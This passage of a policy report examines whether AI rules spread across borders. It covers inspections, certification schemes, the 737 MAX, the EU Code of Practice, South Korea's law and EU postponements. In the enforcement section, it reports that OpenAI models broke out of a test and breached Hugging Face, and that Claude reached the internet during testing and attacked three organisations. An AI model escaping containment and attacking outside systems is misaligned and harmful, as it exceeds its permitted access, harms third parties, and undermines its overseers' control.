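Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety however the developer and specialist divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. In a version of their model where the two renegotiate their shares after learning the rule, a requirement of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49, and the developer ends up with all the profit.

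Requirements on both companies work much better. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do it. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which is why the last row of the table has higher profits as well as higher safety. The higher profits also give AI companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

The model contains no countries, so any conclusion about borders is an inference. If a host country regulated only its own adapters, and only weakly, a foreign developer could spend less on safety and leave local firms to make up the difference. A developer that sells one AI model worldwide would be unlikely to do this for one small country, since its customers elsewhere would notice the drop in quality. The danger would be greater if many countries regulated only their own adapters because adapters were the easier target.

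The model also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply at the same cost. In practice, a medical software firm can test its product on patients' questions, but it can't protect the developer's weights from theft.

The EU considered a rule of roughly this kind in November 2021, when a compromise text exempted general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules unless their makers explicitly intended them for high-risk uses. Another text in May 2022 put duties on providers of general-purpose systems too, and the final Act regulates both developers and adapters. Adapters can also use contracts to pass some duties back to developers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected firms that use general-purpose models in high-risk products to demand that the developer comply with some of the rules, and perhaps to pay extra for it.

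### Inspectors and conditions

Drug regulators have long dealt with products whose safety depends on a foreign factory. Testing a sample of pills won't show whether the factory falsifies its records or cleans its equipment between batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sends inspectors to plants in India, China and elsewhere. It has no authority on foreign soil, but it can turn away drugs from a plant that fails an inspection or refuses one. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 drugs from two Indian plants owned by Ranbaxy, a large maker of generic medicines.

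Inspection on this scale is hard even for the FDA. Also in 2008, dozens of Americans died after receiving contaminated heparin, a blood thinner whose active ingredient came from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected.

A host country could require AI companies to let inspectors into their offices and data centres as a condition of selling in its market. Inspectors could check how a company protects its model weights and what its staff do with unreleased models, neither of which a host country can learn by using the product. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, but gives it no right to enter a company's offices in San Francisco.

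Even if Europe gave itself that right, its inspectors would have no AI rules comparably detailed and widely accepted to the manufacturing rules that drug inspectors use. The American government would also probably not welcome them, and might refuse to let them near the most advanced models. In June 2026, it blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

A host country could require a company to prove its good conduct without visiting the company. For example, it could allow sales only if an independent auditor confirmed that the company protects all its models, including unreleased ones. Such a condition applies to the company rather than the product, so it could cover the company's internal use of its models. The EU used a similar condition to change how Canadians trapped animals for fur.

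Private buyers already impose conditions like these on small suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, describes organisations that may have to follow the Act even where it does not legally apply to them, because European clients write audit clauses and supplier obligations into contracts or expect evidence of AI governance before doing business. A small African software firm can hardly refuse its biggest European client. But this depends on the buyer having more power than the seller, so a European hospital has little hope of auditing OpenAI.

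Access to the market also has to be worth more to the company than what it would give up by complying. The EU could probably insist on an audit, because an audit costs little compared with the revenue from a market of 450 million people. If it insisted that a company stop using AI to speed up its own research, the company might give up the European market to keep its lead over its rivals.

### Certifying countries

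Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the conditions apply to governments instead of companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each country that regulated its AI industry well enough. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests making both restrictions a requirement for certification, so that a country could not join and keep trading freely with those that stayed out.

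This would leave the home country to inspect its own companies, and foreigners would check only whether it did so properly. That is a much smaller task than inspecting every developer, and easier for a government to accept. It would also change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between governments, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. A country with lax rules would lose customers and supplies instead of winning business.

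The proposal borrows from existing bodies in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then scrutinize customers from those countries more closely. The United States also assesses other countries' aviation regulators itself. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's regulator, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the rating was restored in 2023.

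In these cases the country doing the judging was usually large and strict. With AI, the United States is the country most likely to fail a strict test, and it makes most of the leading models and designs most of the chips. If it stayed out, the scheme's members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which would soon be a large share of everything they import. They would also have few inputs to withhold from the United States, although the Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The scheme would work well against a small country that wanted to become a haven for careless developers, but it would work against the United States only if Washington supported it from the start. No government had set up such an organisation by December 2026.

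### The Boeing 737 MAX

Testing every foreign product again is expensive, so most countries rely on another regulator's approval instead of checking thoroughly themselves. New Zealand, for example, has written the EU's CE safety mark into its own rules. This approach is only as reliable as the regulator that gives the approval, and its best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development but did not properly update the analysis it had given the FAA, and it left the system out of the pilots' manual.

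Aviation authorities have agreements to recognise much of each other's work, so regulators around the world approved the plane with limited checks of their own. In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air asked about simulator training for its pilots, and Boeing talked it out of the idea. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

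Weak regulation in a leading country can reduce safety abroad even without a race to the bottom. Neither Indonesia nor Ethiopia had relaxed its rules to compete with the United States. They had trusted the American regulator and so repeated its mistakes.

Foreign regulators also showed that they could stop relying on the FAA. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and the EU a day later, both before the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes itself, and let the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. It could do this because it had its own engineers and Europe controls its own airspace.

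The parallel with AI is imperfect because the United States does not license frontier models, so other countries have no American approval to copy. But five leading developers have agreed to let a federal body test their models before release, and a country without its own experts may rely on those tests alone. If the tests missed something, that country could block an online service, as regulators grounded the MAX, but it could not withdraw a model that its residents had already downloaded.

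## Have strict foreign rules changed how AI companies behave elsewhere?

EU rules have probably changed what some AI companies write in their safety documents worldwide, but there is much less evidence that the rules have changed how companies train, test or guard their models. Companies have released several products in Europe months later than elsewhere, sometimes in a different version. Few governments have copied the AI Act, and South Korea's law, the most similar one in force, is much milder.

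### What the Code of Practice asks

Any effect of foreign rules on frontier companies most likely comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act gives the makers of general-purpose models broad duties, and the code sets out one accepted way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all of these companies, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

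A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promises to write a framework for managing its models' risks before it releases the models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must sort risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and forecast when they will reach it. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. In most cases it must give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. It must report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days.

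The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model before release. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to reduce risks.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers had signed.

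A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing gives a company limited legal protection. Under the Act, only following an official technical standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also given up its power to make a code binding on companies that have not signed.

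### Did the safety frameworks change?

By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a safety framework for their most capable models, over half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The EU code cannot explain most of these frameworks. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had promised to publish a framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, five months before the EU finished the code, which Meta later refused to sign.

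The contents of companies' safety frameworks are a better test of the code's influence. The code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Most company frameworks already covered weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, but few covered manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections to their frameworks during 2025 on harmful manipulation, models whose goals differ from their developers', and models that copy themselves.

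Google DeepMind is the clearest case. Its February 2025 safety framework had no category for manipulation, but the company added one in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code of practice. Google uses the same framework for its frontier models everywhere, so the change applied worldwide. California's SB 53 is a poor explanation for the change, because it does not cover manipulation and Governor Newsom signed it a week after Google's update. But Google's researchers had been studying manipulation for some time, and the company might have added the category without the code.

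In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracked, although drafts of the European code already included manipulation. It signed the code three months later.

California's law better explains how much companies publish than the European code does, because it requires large developers to publish the safety framework itself rather than a summary. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it alongside its existing safety policy. People in other countries can read that document too, so California may have done more for public transparency in Europe than the European code has.

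AI companies have also influenced the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before drafting of the code began, and the code includes many of the same measures, such as tiers of dangerous capability with matching safeguards. A company's framework may therefore resemble the code because the drafters drew on such frameworks, rather than because the code influenced the company.

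The code does not seem to have made the frameworks uniform, either. In February 2026 they still differed in how they defined risk tiers, how often companies would test models, and how much margin they left between a test result and the danger level. Some companies said they might delete a dangerous model's weights, while others said only that they would pause development. The code leaves most of these choices to the companies, so their frameworks could differ and still comply.

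A written framework also doesn't guarantee safe conduct. One study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI output and worst on protecting model weights, which is hard for foreign officials to check.

### The same model with different paperwork

Researchers disagree about whether companies will follow the code everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises both positions. Christoph argued in 2026 that compliance with AI rules is much easier to limit to one region than compliance with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. To meet the GDPR, many firms had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a company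 can sell the same model everywhere, write full documentation for its European customers and give everyone else the minimum.

Iradukunda had argued in 2025 that signatories would in effect apply the code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

Both can be right, because the code covers confidential paperwork as well as safety measures. Christoph accepts that the most capable models may be an exception, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build those models. The code asks companies to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable but lets them set the criteria, so a company whose practice already meets its own criteria does not have to change the model.

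### Companies that cite the AI Act

The most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company, which collected 2,973 companies' public statements about their use of AI. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reported for Euronews that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. That percentage is a share of only the companies that cited the Act, so it represents a small number of companies.

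| | Share of the row above | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 390 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Are American | 35% | 34 |

The 34 American companies are about 1 percent of those studied, but they include a fifth of the American information technology firms in the data. That is the highest rate of any American sector, so the Act does get attention where European sales matter most. The foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based".

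Citing a law is weak evidence of safer conduct. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) relies on what companies disclose, and it concludes that they describe principles and committees far more often than they show how controls work from day to day. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies reported a policy requiring human oversight of their AI systems. Companies that cite the EU AI Act tend to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, but large firms with compliance departments are more likely both to have these and to write about European law. The figures also cover a single year, so they cannot show that any company changed its behaviour after the EU passed the Act.

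Also, most of the 2,973 companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. A bank that mentions the Act in its annual report has no influence over how OpenAI trains a model.

Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The location of their headquarters doesn't establish this, because the Act also reaches companies abroad, as Hajdari later explains. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* gives the example of a Nigerian firm that may fall under the Act because a European lender relies on a credit score the firm calculates in Lagos. An American software company with European customers may likewise cite the Act because it has to obey it.

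The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates the law's direct reach over foreign companies from the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules elsewhere. Only the second would show that the Act had changed how companies behave outside Europe without a new law there. The foundation's count includes both without separating them.

### Where the Act hardly appears

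Other documents rarely mention the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched public material created on the Hugging Face platform up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about 1 in 3,000.

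Two people classified every mention by hand. In the model descriptions, 94 percent of mentions were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two in which the owner claimed to comply or told users that compliance was their job. These statements rarely explained how the model complied. In the discussion forums, 15 threads accused somebody of breaking the Act, but one user started ten of them.

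The share of pages that mention the Act understates its influence, because most uploads are small projects that are not subject to the duties for general-purpose models. Open-source developers are also exempt from some of those duties, and a company may address its legal obligations somewhere other than these pages. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless note a stark contrast with the GDPR, since statements about compliance with that law are common.

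Privacy policies show how companies have responded to the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares 74 successive versions of the policies of leading language-model companies from five countries, sentence by sentence. Most of the 3,463 edits coincided with product launches or regulatory action, and companies often responded late to regulators. Companies also copied and adapted one another's clauses, so wording that one company adopts for a European regulator can appear in a rival's policy. Some replaced references to particular laws with vaguer phrases.

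That study ended in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so it could hardly have detected their effect. It does show that even the GDPR, the standard example of a European rule that companies apply worldwide, has not led to one policy for all users. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for four weeks in 2023, OpenAI gave users in every country a setting to keep their conversations out of training. But it offered only Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training.

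The Act's rule on training data is a more direct test, because anyone can check whether companies have published the required summaries, which must follow a Commission template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summary. It found only five to assess, mostly from open-source developers, and all passed except the one for Microsoft's Phi model. Small teams at Hugging Face and the Swiss project Apertus had met the requirement, so it was not too hard for the largest companies.

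Leading companies ignored the rule in Europe, probably in large part because the Commission could not yet fine anyone in March, so it can hardly have raised their standards elsewhere. Their noncompliance also suggests that signing the code, as OpenAI and Google had both done, did not guarantee that a company would meet the Act's less convenient duties.

### Later in Europe, or not at all

Companies have often released AI products in the EU later than in the United States. In the best-known cases, the legal obstacle was usually a law older than the AI Act.

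| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta called EU regulation unpredictable |
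| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None specified |

All of these dates fall before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The cases show that companies are willing to treat Europe as a separate market, but not how they respond to the Act's safety rules. Apple, for example, was worried about a rule requiring it to open its phones to competitors' products, which has little to do with whether its AI is dangerous.

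The delays also had different effects. Meta's assistant arrived in Europe with only some of the features Americans had, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on European users' data. European privacy law therefore changed the product, though mainly for Europeans. With the Llama licence, Meta left the strict market instead. It offered the same models under the same licence everywhere else, and the EU's rules had no visible effect on the models.

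At least one withdrawal applied everywhere. The British company Stability AI retired two of its image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, to tidy up its range of models and get ahead of the AI Act's requirements for 2026, according to a notice quoted by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. This is a small effect, because retiring old models costs little and people who had already downloaded them could keep using them. But the company stopped offering the models outside Europe too, as Bradford's theory predicts.

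Some survey evidence suggests that delays are common. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with rules. Sixty percent reported delays in getting access to the most advanced AI models. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it cannot be the only cause. The firms were also describing their own regulators, and many would have had reason to emphasise the burden.

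*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the effect is less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more hopeful. It concedes that American companies responded to the EU's 2022 law on online content by changing only their European services, but argues that running separate systems of AI governance would be too complicated and risky. That may be true of a company's internal procedures, but the product launches suggest that it is much less true of features and release dates.

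### The Commission's first cases

The European Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had ordered some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing those models. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data.

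The EU AI Act lets European officials demand an account of what happens inside American AI labs, and they can fine a company that fails to answer a formal request. It is less clear whether they can verify what the company tells them.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said it was high time for these companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

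By 9 October the Commission had formally asked both companies about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026), and in November it asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

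By 6 December, the European Commission had opened no formal investigation and had not fined any company under the rules for general-purpose models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January. It also quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

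Both incidents happened during testing, which creates a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, the Act will cover some of the internal activity that is hardest to control through foreign markets. Otherwise, a company's most dangerous experiments may stay outside the Act until it releases a model.

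A successful case could improve safety well beyond Europe, because better containment would protect organisations everywhere. But the companies also had other strong reasons to fix the problem, including embarrassment and the risk of being sued in American courts. Even if their practices improved, it would be hard to tell how much the EU had contributed.

The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain think the Commission is poorly equipped to check what AI companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like test results and the computing power used in training.

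### South Korea and other laws modelled on the Act

South Korea is the main test of whether other governments copy the EU's AI Act. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's law came into force, and the Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. The two laws are broadly similar. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as one of a series of risk-based laws that began with the EU's. It lists transparency duties for generative AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider obligations for "high-impact" uses in sensitive fields.

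| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers extra safety duties for models | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, along with other criteria |
| Developers caught by those duties | Probably about 12 | None, in the government's view in January 2026 |
| Banned uses of AI | Several, such as social scoring | None |
| Maximum fine for a model developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
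| Fines possible | Since August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year |

Most of the differences make the Korean law weaker than the EU's. It classifies risks more simply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that operators of high-impact systems only have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The authorities can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes enforcement as intentionally light. The transparency rules for generative AI are close to the EU's but narrower.

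When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all the criteria for the law's safety duties for frontier models. The duties look strict, since an operator whose system meets the criteria may have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, protect users and report to the government. xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, probably exceeded the computing criterion of 10^26 operations, so the government must have thought that such models fell short on the other criteria.

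South Korea's aims were also different. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government put promoting its industry so far ahead of regulating it that the regulation became largely symbolic. The government renamed the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. Korean lawmakers had been discussing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission proposed the European Act, so some of the law would probably exist without the European one. As with its chemical law, South Korea seems to have borrowed a European structure and changed the contents to suit its own industry, but this time the result was much laxer than the original.

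Even so, among the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, South Korea was the only one besides the EU with a law in force requiring AI providers across the whole economy to assess serious risks. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the sample were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

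Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put mandatory duties on AI providers, but none of the four had passed by the end of July 2026. Greenleaf cites Chile as an example of a legislature imitating the Act. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April. Vietnam, which was not in the sample, passed an AI law in December 2025 that, like the Act, sorts AI systems by risk.

Other governments chose not to copy the EU's approach. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Singapore have mostly relied on existing laws or voluntary guidance, according to CEPA. Switzerland also rejected the EU's approach but wants its rules to be compatible with the EU's, to protect Swiss firms. This is a weaker form of trading up, in which exporters' needs influence a law without making it as strict as the one abroad.

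The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching AI products in South Korea. They may have to label AI-generated content or prepare extra documents. But the fines are small, and the South Korean government believes no model exceeds the safety threshold, so the law gives a frontier company little reason to change a model it sells worldwide.

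## Has American light regulation weakened AI safety commitments abroad?

American policy has probably weakened governments' joint AI safety commitments, but there is less evidence that it has weakened other countries' laws. The EU postponed part of its AI Act in 2026, mostly for European reasons, and kept the duties on frontier companies. Britain delayed a frontier AI bill, and Canada did not revive a lapsed AI bill. Fear of falling behind the United States seems to have played some part in both countries.

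Light regulation in the United States can by itself make foreign governments worry about their own competitiveness. The Trump administration has also campaigned against other countries' digital rules, but a government with strict rules at home could do the same.

### What the EU postponed

The EU's most important retreat is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that helps guide a surgical robot. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

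| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
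| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, so OpenAI and Google had the same safety duties after it as before. The EU did make one minor concession to them by giving up its power to make a code of practice binding on companies that refuse to sign.

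The omnibus also loosened some rules permanently. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take steps to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps AI that only improves convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk category. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act, although the European Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machines.

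Other changes made the Act stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the new rule on sexual images as the ninth banned practice. The omnibus text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk, but after campaigners and data protection authorities objected, the final law kept a simpler form of registration.

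### Why it postponed them

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Engineers use these standards to work out in detail how to meet a legal duty. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Under the original date, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 without knowing how the authorities would judge them.

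Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) therefore called the proposal "calibration, not capitulation". That description fits the delay, but late standards cannot explain the permanent changes. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that its proposal would save businesses and authorities up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from removing the duty to train staff, and €68 million to €204 million would come from the delay. Since the final law kept a weaker version of the training duty, the actual saving is probably smaller.

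The permanent changes have more to do with competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the European Commission on why Europe's economy had fallen behind. He argued that excessive regulation could hold back European companies compared with those in "other blocs". In October EU leaders asked for action on the report, and on 8 November they called for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election just three days earlier, so his administration cannot have started the process.

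Draghi still used the United States as his main comparison for Europe. But he also blamed expensive energy, fragmented capital markets and low investment, so lighter American regulation was only one of several differences that worried him. His report shows that European leaders wanted to catch up with the United States, but it doesn't show that they would have kept the stricter rules if Congress had passed an AI law.

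Businesses on both sides of the Atlantic also lobbied for the omnibus. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. CCIA Europe, which represents large American technology companies, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which the final law adopted. The Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so the match is weak evidence of CCIA's influence.

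EU officials deny that any foreign government influenced the omnibus, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*. The foundation, which is linked to Germany's Green party, also mentions rumours that European officials were discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

The contents of the omnibus are better evidence than the denials or the rumours. American officials wanted Europe to go easier on American technology companies, but the omnibus left those companies' most demanding duties in place. Most of its relief went to the makers and users of high-risk systems, many of them European employers, hospitals and manufacturers. In banking, by contrast, the EU gave relief on trading, where European banks compete most directly with American ones.

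This is stronger evidence against the idea that American pressure weakens safety rules abroad than against the idea that competition does. Europe has only one or two developers of the most capable models to protect, so its governments had less reason to relax those duties to help their own industry.

It is also too early to say whether the delay will end on time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. If the remaining standards are late again, businesses will ask for another postponement.

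### The withdrawn liability proposal

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. A victim usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm, which is difficult if only the company understands the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm.

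The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Critics suspected that the Commission had given in to Washington. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, denied this and said that Europe needed to cut bureaucracy to become more competitive.

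The timing is weaker evidence of American influence than it seems, because the Commission prepares its annual work programme well before publishing it. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France had questioned the directive long before Trump's election. Several other governments and much of European industry also disliked it. The domestic explanation is therefore fairly convincing.

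Europeans still have some protection. A revised EU law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. But it mainly compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

### Britain's delayed bill

Before winning Britain's 2024 election, the Labour party promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Those companies had already agreed to let the country's AI Safety Institute test their models, and the planned law would have made such promises binding. Ministers at first hoped to publish a bill by the end of 2024.

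In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. British musicians and writers were then fighting a plan to let AI companies train models on their work, so the second delay had a domestic cause. Britain still has no law on frontier models.

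Of the laws and bills discussed here, this is the best example of a race to the bottom. Britain shelved a rule it had promised, reportedly because the United States had no such rule and might object to it. Britain also had a lot of investment to lose. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies announced plans to invest £31 billion there.

The evidence is limited, however, because the Guardian relied on unnamed sources. The government never said publicly that it had delayed the bill to please Washington. It also badly wanted economic growth and might have put off the bill anyway.

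### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is a weaker example. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy, and it spent more than a year in a parliamentary committee. Critics objected that ministers had consulted too few people and had left most of the important details to later regulations. The bill died on 6 January 2025, before Trump took office, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and suspended parliament.

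American policy may partly explain why the next government did not revive it. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He also made the level playing field argument, saying that it was hard to regulate alone when the United States and China had no interest in constraints. Solomon still planned to regulate privacy and data, so he was rejecting a broad AI law rather than all regulation.

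### The Paris declaration

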